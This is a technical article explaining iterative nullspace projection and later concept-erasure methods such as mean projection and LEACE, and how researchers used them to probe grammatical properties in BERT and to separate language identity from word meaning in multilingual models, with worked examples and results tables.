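# Ravfogel's nullspace projection beyond bias: language identity and contrastive explanations

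## How nullspace projection removes a property from a model's representations

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes a chosen property, such as gender or part of speech, from the numbers a language model uses to represent text. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and tested it on gender bias. The group soon also used it to separate language from word meaning in a multilingual model and to explain why a classifier chose one label over another.

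### One round of projection

At each layer, a language model encodes each word as a list of numbers, or vector, called the word's representation. In BERT, the Google model used in most of the experiments below, each vector has 768 numbers. The numbers have no labels, so a reader cannot directly look up whether the vector contains, say, the word's part of speech.

To test whether a representation encodes a property, researchers usually train a linear classifier, often called a probe. It multiplies each coordinate of the representation by its own weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The property is linearly decodable if some linear classifier does better than always giving the most common answer.

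The weights, written w, also form a vector, and so they point in a direction. The classifier's score depends only on how far a representation x extends along that direction, which is the classifier's rowspace. All the directions at right angles to w make up its nullspace, and moving x about within the nullspace leaves the score unchanged. (With more than two labels there is a weight vector for each, stacked as the rows of a matrix; hence the name.) To delete what the classifier uses, one therefore removes the part of x that lies along w and keeps the rest. The matrix that does this is

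P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is.

In a two-dimensional example, a classifier with weights w = (0.6, 0.8) labels a word with vector x masculine when the score wᵀx is positive. For x = (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Since wᵀw = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the projection subtracts 2w from x, which gives (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every other vector also scores zero after the projection, so this classifier can no longer tell words apart.

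### Why INLP repeats the round

A different classifier may still succeed. Suppose that (2, 1) is the average vector of the masculine words and (−2, −1) the average of the feminine ones. After the projection the averages are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and a new classifier with weights (0.8, −0.6) scores them 1 and −1. INLP deals with this by repetition:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations.
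2. Project all the representations onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a fresh classifier on what is left, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class, the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new classifier's directions are at right angles to those of all earlier classifiers. The successive projections therefore combine into a single projection, P_N, onto the directions that none of the classifiers use.

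In practice, INLP can take many rounds. In *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a plain-language account of the method, Ravfogel and Elazar report that after they deleted three hand-picked gender directions from word embeddings (he minus she, John minus Mary, father minus mother), a classifier could still predict gender with 98.7% accuracy. Deleting the first direction that INLP learned lowered accuracy to 86%, and reaching chance took 35 directions. They attributed this to gender showing up in many separate ways. In a set of short biographies, one learned direction seemed to capture pronouns and another first names, while others had no obvious interpretation.

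The procedure also gives a second projection, P_R = I − P_N. P_N removes the property, while P_R keeps only the directions from which the classifiers could predict it. In the example above, one round gives P_R x = (1.2, 1.6), whose classifier score is still 2, and adding P_N x to P_R x gives the original (2, 1). *It's not Greek to mBERT* (Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses both matrices with the language of a text as the property.

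The main limit of INLP is that it only prevents linear classifiers from recovering a property. The 2020 gender test used GloVe, a set of word vectors that give each word one fixed representation, for the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. Before INLP, a linear classifier told the two biased groups apart with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy fell to 49.3%, which is chance. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, and they warn that the protection holds only if whatever uses the cleaned vectors is linear, like the last layer of a network. Deleting a property in the middle of a network is a weaker intervention, because the later layers are nonlinear and may recover it.

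### From deletion to a test of use

A successful probe shows that a representation contains a property, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for use by removing the property with INLP and measuring how much worse the model does at its ordinary task.

Removing any directions may lower the model's accuracy, so the test needs controls. One control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If accuracy falls as much as it did with INLP, there is no evidence that the model used the property. Another control gives the model the property's correct labels as extra input and retrains its final layer. If accuracy then fails to recover, INLP must have removed more than the property.

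The main experiment removed six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The input in this experiment included the original word, so accuracy started at about 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy before (%) | After INLP (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (the word's grammatical role) | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
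| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, well above the roughly 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not reduce the model's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could identify a property and how much removing it reduced performance.

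The dependency-label result at the top of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Deleting those labels removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions was nearly as destructive. Returning the correct labels raised accuracy only to 73.78%, so INLP had destroyed other information too. When the word was hidden and BERT had to predict it from context, as in its training, accuracy was 4.67% whether dependency labels or random directions were deleted. The result for coarse part of speech is stronger. With the word hidden, deleting part of speech lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.55%. Most of the loss was on function words. Accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78% to 4%, compared with a drop from 43% to 34% on nouns.

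The same work confirms the concern that later layers can recover a removed property. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

A deeper objection concerns what the probe learns. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for one property will often put weight on features that merely correlate with it, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because standard training favours a wide gap between the classes, and the correlated features can widen it. Projection then damages those features too. In their example, a classifier predicts profession without using gender at all. One round of INLP against gender mixes the profession and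 gender features, and the classifier becomes less accurate and starts to depend on gender. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from the drop in accuracy that the classifier had used gender before the projection.

### Mean projection and LEACE

Later researchers also removed properties by projection but chose the directions differently. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) showed that removing gender does not require as many directions as INLP uses. On BERT representations of biographies, one round of INLP lowered the accuracy of gender prediction only from 99.32% to 98.98%. A hundred rounds lowered it to 53.21%, about chance, but also reduced the accuracy of profession prediction from 79.14% to 71.94%. The paper's method searches for the projection that most hinders any linear classifier. Removing a single direction this way lowered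 gender accuracy to 52.48% and left profession accuracy at 78.86%.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why the classifier's direction is a poor one to remove. INLP usually uses a support vector machine, which sets its boundary by the points nearest to the other class and largely ignores where most of the points lie. Their alternative, mean projection, trains no classifier. It computes the average vector of each class and removes the direction between the two averages. In the two-dimensional example, that direction runs from (−2, −1) to (2, 1). Removing it moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step and leaves one dimension for other information, whereas a second round of INLP would have left none.

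On the GloVe gender test with two classes, one mean projection removed gender as well as 14 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the rest of the space less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while the full run of INLP changed 43. The 2020 experiments had found one apparent advantage for INLP, which was that it brought word similarities closer to human judgements. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got nearly the same gain by following mean projection with random projections, which suggests that the gain came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender.

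The theory behind mean projection came a year later. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the standard (convex) measures of error, if and only if all classes have the same average representation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score on the class's average vector. With a convex measure, its error is therefore at least what it would be if every point sat at its class's average. If the averages coincide, the classifier would give all those points the same score, which amounts to a constant guess.

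Many projections satisfy this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the representations least, measured by average squared distance. A formula gives it directly, with no training loop:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of the representations. W rescales the data so that they spread equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Q projects onto the directions that, after rescaling, vary together with the property. LEACE centres and rescales x, picks out the part that carries the property, scales that part back and subtracts it. INLP and mean projection always move a point at right angles to the directions they keep, but LEACE need not. Using the correlations in the data lets it preserve more of the data.

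When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing for 18 part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly decodable, whereas LEACE removed 17. Because its edits are so small, LEACE can also erase a property at every layer in turn, so that later layers have no linear trace of it to pass on. According to Belrose and colleagues, doing this with INLP turns the model's output into gibberish.

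In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared the three methods on the BERT experiment, for the three properties whose data they could obtain. The figures are word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which started at 94.12.

| What was removed | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
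|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| As many random directions | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| As many random directions | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| As many random directions | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

INLP failed its control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions instead did more harm. The control was probably partly at fault. In the version with hidden words, INLP's 738 directions for dependency labels overlapped so much that they removed only 425 of the 768 dimensions, while 738 random directions would remove all but about 30. The newer methods avoid this problem because they remove only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, and removing that many random directions does almost no harm. On this evidence, BERT does use grammatical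 information, but far less than the 2020 figures implied. Removing fine-grained part of speech lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original experiment.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues advise trying mean projection first, because it needs less computation, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts. INLP is still widely used. Dobrzeniecka's group counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it and mention neither alternative. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which Ravfogel co-wrote, instead uses LEACE to remove the source or language of documents from their representations.

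LEACE has the same linear limit, and it also leaves a problem that Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020. A property such as gender can be undetectable across a whole dataset but detectable within part of it, such as among nurses. They addressed this by training each round's classifier on a single profession. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when a yes-or-no property is statistically associated with a yes-or-no task, no representation can make the property linearly undetectable both overall and within each task label unless it loses all linear information about the task. Whoever erases a property must therefore choose between the two, and He and colleagues offer a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task label instead of overall.

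## Separating language from word meaning in multilingual BERT

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is a version of BERT that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Training hid about 15% of the word pieces in a text, and the model learned to predict them from the rest. It received no parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). Even so, when researchers train mBERT further on an English task, such as tagging parts of speech, it can often do the task in other languages. This suggests that mBERT represents words with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language. It must also encode which language a text is in, since it very rarely fills a gap in an English sentence with a Chinese word.

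Gonen and colleagues tested a simple account of how both kinds of information fit into one vector. On their hypothesis, every representation v is the sum of two parts at right angles to each other:

v = v_lang + v_lex.

Here v_lang identifies the language, and v_lex represents the word's meaning in a form shared across languages. After INLP training with language as the property, P_R v serves as v_lang and P_N v as v_lex.

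Any such projection splits every vector into two parts at right angles, so the equation would hold even if the hypothesis were wrong. If the hypothesis is right, v_lex contains meaning but not language identity, and v_lang the reverse. Gonen and colleagues did not measure how much meaning v_lang carries.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that language can in principle be separated cleanly from meaning, because 30 extra dimensions, at right angles to those for meaning, are enough to mark 7,000 languages. But in the small models that they trained on up to 100 languages, language differences took up as much as half of the available dimensions, and the main directions for language overlapped heavily with the main directions for meaning. If the same is true of mBERT, deleting the language directions also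 deletes some meaning.

### Finding the language directions

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used transcripts of TED talks in 15 languages: English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Hebrew, Korean, Japanese, and Chinese, with Taiwan and the mainland counted separately. According to their released code, they took 5,000 examples per language, each a random token (a word or piece of a word) from one sentence.

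They ran 20 rounds of INLP on the last layer's representations, which depend on the surrounding sentence. Separately, they ran 20 rounds on the output embeddings, a table with one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. To predict a word, mBERT multiplies the last-layer vector by every output embedding, and the token with the highest score is its top prediction.

Elazar and colleagues note that each round of INLP removes as many dimensions as there are labels, so 20 rounds with 15 languages remove up to 300 of mBERT's 768 dimensions. The averages of 15 languages differ along at most 14 directions. By the theorem in *LEACE*, removing only those directions would hide the language from every linear classifier. The other 286 or so removed dimensions may have carried other information.

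### Clustering words by language

The first experiment used k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance without using labels. Gonen and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of languages and used V-measure to score how well the groups matched the languages. The score is 100% when they match exactly and close to zero when they are unrelated.

| Representation | V-measure, output embeddings (%) | V-measure, last layer (%) |
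|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.5 | 80.5 |
| Language part only | 61.8 | 90.35 |
| Language part deleted | 11.5 | 11.4 |

The rise in the second row is not surprising, since INLP picks directions that separate languages. The fall in the third row is better evidence because k-means uses distances rather than a linear classifier, and its clusters also lost nearly all trace of the language.

The embeddings separate languages less well from the start, partly because languages share tokens, and a shared token has the same output embedding in each language. In the token lists from *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), 3,911 of the 8,552 French tokens are also on the English list.

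After projection onto the language part, the last layer also separated the two kinds of Chinese, but the embeddings did not. Gonen and colleagues suggest that differences in topic or syntax may explain the separation. If so, some of the "language" directions are topic directions, and deleting them removes more than language. Kumar and colleagues later raised the same problem about INLP in general.

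### Predicting words without the language part

The second experiment tested whether v_lex keeps the meaning. Gonen and colleagues took 6,000 random tokens in English sentences and compared mBERT's predictions for each before and after deleting the language part from the last-layer vector, the output embeddings, or both. A classifier labelled each prediction as English or not. To check that the predictions still made sense, they measured the cosine similarity between the original word and the top ten predictions, using a separate set of multilingual word vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

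| Language part deleted from | English first guesses (%) | English words in top 10 (%) | English words in top 50 (%) | Average similarity to original word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.1 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 0.471 |
| Output embeddings | 90.6 | 52.0 | 43.7 | 0.443 |
| Last layer | 90.8 | 48.4 | 40.3 | 0.460 |
| Both | 86.8 | 41.4 | 32.5 | 0.438 |

The first guess hardly changed, probably because the word was still visible in the sentence and mBERT repeated it. In all four examples in the paper, the first guess is the original word both before and after the deletions. The lower guesses changed more. For "mother", the top ten originally included three translations (*madre*, *Mutter* and *moeder*) along with "father", "native", "Mary", "true" and "the". After both deletions, those five English words were gone, and the list contained "mother", "mothers", seven translations and one stray Arabic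 word. The translations were in Dutch, Russian, Polish, Greek, German, Persian, and Spanish or Italian. INLP was not trained on Polish, Greek, German or Persian, so the effect extends beyond the training languages.

The experiment lacks the random-direction control that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing. This matters little for the clustering result, because removing 300 random directions out of 768 roughly preserves the relative distances between vectors, so the language clusters would probably have survived.

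It matters more for the predictions, because any damage to the vectors could push unrelated words into the top 50, and most of mBERT's vocabulary is not English. The similarity check is meant to rule this out, but the paper doesn't report how far similarity would fall if the new guesses were noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop from 76.7% to 32.5% comes from removing language information and how much from removing so many dimensions.

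Indirect evidence suggests that most of the effect comes from language. Removing 264 random directions did little harm to English BERT in the amnesic-probing experiment, and random damage is unlikely to produce seven translations of "mother". Later studies do include a random-direction control. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), for example, tests directions in a bilingual model against five random sets of the same size.

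### Subtracting each language's average

In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019) had already used a simpler way to remove language identity. They treated it as a constant shift, averaging the representations of many sentences in a language and subtracting this average from the representation of each sentence in that language. The reasoning is that the meanings of individual sentences cancel out in the average, leaving what all the sentences share, such as common function words.

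Gonen and colleagues objected that Libovický and colleagues studied only what was left after the subtraction and did not show that the subtracted part encodes language. The objection is only partly fair, because when Libovický and colleagues grouped the averages by similarity, the groups matched language families with a V-measure of 82%, compared with 62% for random groups.

The subtraction does not remove language completely, however. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020), a fuller version of the work, reports that a linear classifier identified a sentence's language with 96.0% accuracy before the subtraction and 85.3% after it. The 2019 version had reported a much larger fall, from 91.9% to 28.5%. Both results after subtraction are far above chance. Under the *LEACE* theorem, equal averages would have left the classifier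 guessing, so the subtraction probably left them somewhat unequal. With fixed word vectors in 44 languages, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is about chance, as the theorem predicts.

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) gives further evidence that averages capture much of what distinguishes languages. It describes each language by its average representation and the directions in which its representations vary most. In the deeper layers, projecting one language's representations onto another's directions did little harm as long as the first language's average was preserved. Most of the difference between languages in those layers was therefore a difference in averages.

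It is less clear whether subtraction makes mBERT more useful across languages. When Libovický and colleagues used similarity to find a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates, subtraction raised accuracy from 77.6% to 83.8%. But in *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020), Liu, Hsu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in ten of eleven languages on another collection of sentences, for example from 75.4% to 73.5% in German and from 61.0% to 51.2% in Vietnamese. Subtracting one language's average and adding the other's improved accuracy in eight of the eleven. Liu and colleagues explain that subtraction alone can shorten the vectors, so a small error in the estimated average changes their direction more.

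Unlike INLP, subtraction keeps all 768 dimensions and leaves the distances between sentences of the same language unchanged. But it requires knowing the language of each text beforehand, whereas INLP applies the same matrix P_N to every text.

### Two ways of translating words

Gonen and colleagues also used averages to translate single words. Neither of the paper's two translation methods uses INLP.

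The first method swaps one language's average for another's. To translate an English word into French, it takes the word's output embedding v and computes

v′ = v − μ_English + μ_French,

where μ is the average output embedding of random tokens in a language. It then ranks the whole vocabulary by how well each token's output embedding matches v′.

The second method gives mBERT the prompt "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is:" with the English word and the target language filled in. mBERT then predicts a hidden word at the end. Gonen and colleagues tried seven wordings and used the best. Three of the others failed completely, including "How do you say 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE?"

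The test words came from NorthEuraLex, a database with translations of 1,016 words, and covered 11 target languages. Requiring both words in a pair to be single tokens in mBERT's vocabulary left 2,851 pairs, with 452 for Spanish but only 42 for Korean. The baseline picked the tokens nearest to the English word's own embedding. All three rankings excluded the English word itself.

| Method | Correct at first guess (%) | Correct word in top 10 (%) | Correct word in top 100 (%) |
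|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word | 3.6 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Swapping averages | 10.5 | 46.3 | 73.7 |
| Written prompt | 44.9 | 70.3 | 84.5 |

The swap does not use INLP, but it is closely related to the hypothesis. If P_N removes all linearly decodable information about language, it makes the averages of all the languages equal. Then P_N μ_English = P_N μ_French, and so P_N v′ = P_N v. The swap therefore changes v_lang and leaves v_lex unchanged. It nearly triples the baseline's accuracy at the first guess, which supports the idea of a separate language part. But the swap still fails nine times out of ten. This suggests that v_lang varies between words in a language, or that a word and its translation have slightly different v_lex.

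### Is the translation knowledge nonlinear?

The prompt recovers about four times as many translations as the swap on the first guess. Because the prompt runs through all of mBERT's nonlinear layers while the swap only adds and subtracts, Gonen and colleagues infer that mBERT stores most of its translation knowledge nonlinearly.

The comparison does not establish this, partly because the gap depends on the measure. It is 34 points for the first guess but only 11 for the top 100, so the swap often ends up near the right word without ranking it first.

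The two methods also use different parts of the model. The swap uses only a word's fixed embedding, while the prompt lets 12 layers process the word together with the name of the target language. Those layers may add knowledge that the embeddings lack, and a linear method might be able to extract it from their output. A fairer comparison would apply the swap inside the network.

In their *Study of Cross-Lingual Ability*, Liu and colleagues did something similar. They added the difference between two languages' average representations to every token's representation at a chosen layer and let the remaining layers finish the prediction. At layer 10, adding the English-to-French difference once turned 42% of the output into French, not counting tokens that both languages share, and adding it three times turned 96% into French. But few of the words were correct translations, so a constant shift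 is much better at changing mBERT's output language than at translating. On a 100-point measure of how many words match a reference translation, the best setting scored 12 for French and 23 for Chinese. One output began "girl qui can help me est all la way across town", with only function words changed.

However, Libovický and colleagues (2020) also tested a more flexible linear method than a constant shift. They fitted a full linear map from each language to English, using 500 to 3,000 pairs of translated sentences. Accuracy at finding translated sentences rose to 98.3%, compared with 83.8% for subtracting averages. So a linear map can recover nearly all the information needed to match translations, at least for sentences.

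Matching single words may be different from matching sentences. Choosing among 3,000 sentences is easier than choosing from a vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens. When Libovický and colleagues used a fitted map to match individual words within translated sentences, the score rose by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonen and colleagues show that one constant shift per language pair misses most of the word-translation information in mBERT, but their results do not rule out that a better linear method could find it.

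## What later work found when it removed or reversed language identity

Deleting the language directions from mBERT changed which words it predicted, but the 2020 experiment did not control for general damage. Reversing language identity is a sharper test. If a model uses its language directions to set its output language, moving an English sentence's representation to the Spanish side of those directions should make Spanish words more likely without affecting other languages.

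### Pushing a representation towards another language

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method for this, AlterRep. It splits a representation x into P_N x, the part that the INLP classifiers ignore, and one component cᵢ along each classifier's direction. It then computes

x′ = P_N x + α(s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₘcₘ),

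where sᵢ is 1 if classifier i already gives the wanted answer and −1 if it does not. Because the classifiers' directions are at right angles, flipping one component does not disturb the other classifiers, and all of them end up giving the wanted answer. The number α sets the strength of the push, and α = 0 is ordinary INLP deletion.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the masculine vector (2, 1), with a score of 2, split into (0.8, −0.6), which has no effect on the score, and (1.2, 1.6). Pushing the vector to the feminine side with α = 1 gives (0.8, −0.6) − (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.4, −2.2), whose score is −2. A larger α moves the vector further past the boundary.

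The first experiment with AlterRep tested subject-verb agreement in English. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater", not with "officers", which is in the relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then hid the main verb and pushed its representation to one side or the other. In BERT's middle layers, placing the verb inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. Placing it outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it was only 8% to begin with. Among sentences where BERT had first preferred the wrong form, the drop reached 16 points. Random directions produced no such pattern. Probes could detect relative clauses in every layer, but the intervention had the effect that English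 grammar predicts only in the middle layers.

*Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald, 2023) applied AlterRep to language in the last layer of mBERT and of XLM-R, a similar model that covers 100 languages. They trained INLP classifiers to tell English tokens from Spanish, Finnish, Hindi or Korean ones, one pair at a time. In each test sentence they hid a random word, pushed its representation towards the other language with α = 3, and compared the probabilities of several words before and after. If the hidden word were "cherry" in "I ate a cherry" and the other language were Spanish, they would compare "cherry", its translation *cereza*, a random English word, a random Spanish word and a random word from a third language.

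The push shifted predictions from the original language toward the new one. On mBERT, words in the new language became more likely in 98% of cases, words in the original language nearly always became less likely, and the probabilities of third-language words changed little. General damage to the models would not produce this pattern, so the models use these directions to determine the language of their output.

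However, the push made correct translations more likely no more often than it did random words in the new language. Both became more likely in 98% of cases on mBERT and 92% on XLM-R. For a hidden word after "came to a" in an English sentence about a cat, the top guesses were originally "friend", "house" and "dream". After a push towards Spanish, they were *coma*, "car", "man", *la*, *son*, *del* and *más*, most of which do not fit the sentence.

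Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the push moves the model towards words that are common in the new language. This does little to weaken the two-part hypothesis of Gonen and colleagues. If all Spanish words share one language part, a push along the language directions should add about the same amount to every Spanish word's score, so a translation that was ahead of a random Spanish word would stay ahead by about the same margin. The equal rise shows that the language directions contain no information about particular translations, as the hypothesis predicts. Separately, the odd guesses in the cat example suggest that the rest of the vector often does not rank the right translation first.

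These experiments did not remove language identity completely. Reducing the language classifier to chance accuracy took around 32 rounds of projection, particularly in XLM-R, and by then the model's most likely words were gibberish. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore stopped at four rounds, which kept their measure of word-prediction accuracy above 90%. In a second experiment, with training sentences that mixed two languages, the models withstood 16 rounds and gave similar results.

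The gibberish may come from the particular directions INLP removed, so it does not prove that the models need language information to predict words. With two languages, a single mean projection would remove the same linear information by deleting one direction instead of 32.

### Removing language from search

A search system can represent each text as a single vector, called an embedding, and return the texts whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Language identity can interfere with this, because a German text's embedding may be more similar to those of other German texts than to that of an Italian text about the same subject.

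Fan and colleagues tested this on summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, they pooled about 3,800 summaries, of which 2,048 had a counterpart in the other language. They used LEACE to erase language from all the embeddings and measured how often a summary's counterpart was the first search result. The table gives this share before and after erasure for three of the ten embedding models.

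| Embedding model | German–Italian | German–French | French–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.300 → 0.852 | 0.831 → 0.983 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.600 → 0.765 | 0.596 → 0.767 | 0.968 → 0.979 |
| MiniLM | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.008 → 0.030 | 0.040 → 0.260 |

E5-large's rise from 0.18 to 0.83 was the largest in the experiment. Across the court summaries and two other text collections, erasure helped most where a single direction accounted for much of the variation between embeddings (a correlation of 0.79). In the German and French summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost exactly.

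The same group also tested a version of E5-large on 28 tasks of matching sentences with their translations. Erasure made much less difference here. The largest gain was from 0.283 to 0.500 on the standard accuracy score for these tasks, but 15 of the 28 scores changed by less than 0.01, and none fell by more than 0.01.

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, found almost no benefit from removing language identity. They studied MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, which place images and captions in a shared space so that a user can search for one with the other. Both models work far better in languages that are common on the web than in less common ones, such as Swahili and Telugu. A linear classifier could identify a caption's language with over 99% accuracy, so language information might have been crowding out the content.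 Removing that information with LEACE reduced the classifier's accuracy to about chance, but the models found the right caption for an image about as often as before.

| Captions found at first guess (%) | MetaCLIP-2, common languages | MetaCLIP-2, less common | SigLIP-2, common languages | SigLIP-2, less common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| Language erased by LEACE | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
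| 12 random directions removed | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

INLP gave much the same result. Even after it removed 128 directions, the scores for less common languages changed by no more than 1.5 points, and no group average changed by more than 2.2.

One likely reason for the difference is whether candidates in several languages compete. If embeddings split into a language part and a meaning part, as Gonen and colleagues proposed for mBERT, the similarity of a query q and a candidate c, measured by their dot product, is

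q · c = q_lang · c_lang + q_lex · c_lex.

The first term is about the same for every candidate if they are all in one language, so it does not affect the ranking, but in a mixed-language pool it gives candidates in the query's language a bonus, which erasure removes. In the Swiss test, a German summary was ranked against other German summaries as the match for its Italian counterpart. In the translation tasks, the correct sentence is always in the target language. Han and colleagues report scores for each language separately, which suggests that captions were ranked only against others in the same language.

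This explanation is an inference, and Fan and colleagues offer others. They note that an earlier attempt to use LEACE for multilingual search gave mixed results, and suggest that matching a short query to a document may benefit less from it than matching two documents. Running the same queries against a single-language pool and a mixed pool would test the first explanation directly.

Competition cannot fully explain the results, because erasure helps only if the remaining part of the vector represents meaning well. After erasure, MiniLM still found only 2.3% of the German–Italian counterparts. Han and colleagues traced the weakness of their models to a similar cause. Three layers before the end of the text encoder, they replaced the vector that summarises a Swahili caption with the one from the English caption of the same image. This raised MetaCLIP-2's success rate in Swahili from 22.1%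 to 69.1%. Using the vector of an unrelated English caption instead lowered the rate across the less common languages from 44.1% to 7.7%. The original vectors were therefore missing the caption's content, which deleting language directions could not supply.

### Suppressing language while a model reasons

Large language models usually solve problems better in English than in, say, Bengali. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed that language information interferes with reasoning and that suppressing it partway through the model would help.

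Their method does not use INLP or any other classifier. At each layer, it averages the final-token representations of many problems in each language. It then splits these averages into one vector that all the languages share and a set of directions, U, along which they differ. In the middle layers, it replaces each representation h with

h′ = h − λUUᵀh,

where UUᵀh is the part of h along the language directions and λ is the fraction to remove. In the upper layers λ is negative, which strengthens the language part so that the model still answers in the right language. Without this step, answers drifted towards English as the method removed more.

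Zhao and colleagues tested the edit in ten open models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Average accuracy rose in all ten, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. It also rose in every model on a commonsense test and a knowledge test, by up to 5.9 points. The edit raised one small model's accuracy from 55.8% to 59.0%, close to the 60.3% it reached with further training by reinforcement learning.

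Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used two probes to examine what this kind of edit removes. They trained one to identify languages from the original representations, then froze it and tested it on the edited ones. They retrained the other on the edited representations. If only the frozen probe fails, the edit has disrupted one way of identifying the language but has not removed the information that identifies it.

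Removing ten directions lowered the frozen probe's accuracy from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three of four models. The retrained probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% in every test. Removing the directions of greatest variation, chosen without any language labels, lowered the frozen probe's accuracy about as much.

By the *LEACE* theorem, deleting all ten directions along which the averages of eleven languages can differ should have made the retrained probe fail too. But the deletion makes the averages equal only for the texts used to compute them. Punglia and colleagues took the directions from machine-translated competition problems and ran the probes on professionally translated school problems, whose averages probably still differed along other directions.

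They then tested 37 versions of the edit on the language model Qwen2.5-7B and counted how many answers were both correct and in the language of the question. The table compares the unedited model with the two best versions.

| Edit | Correct (%) | In the right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half strength (highest accuracy) | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
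| One direction, full strength (most answers meeting both tests) | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

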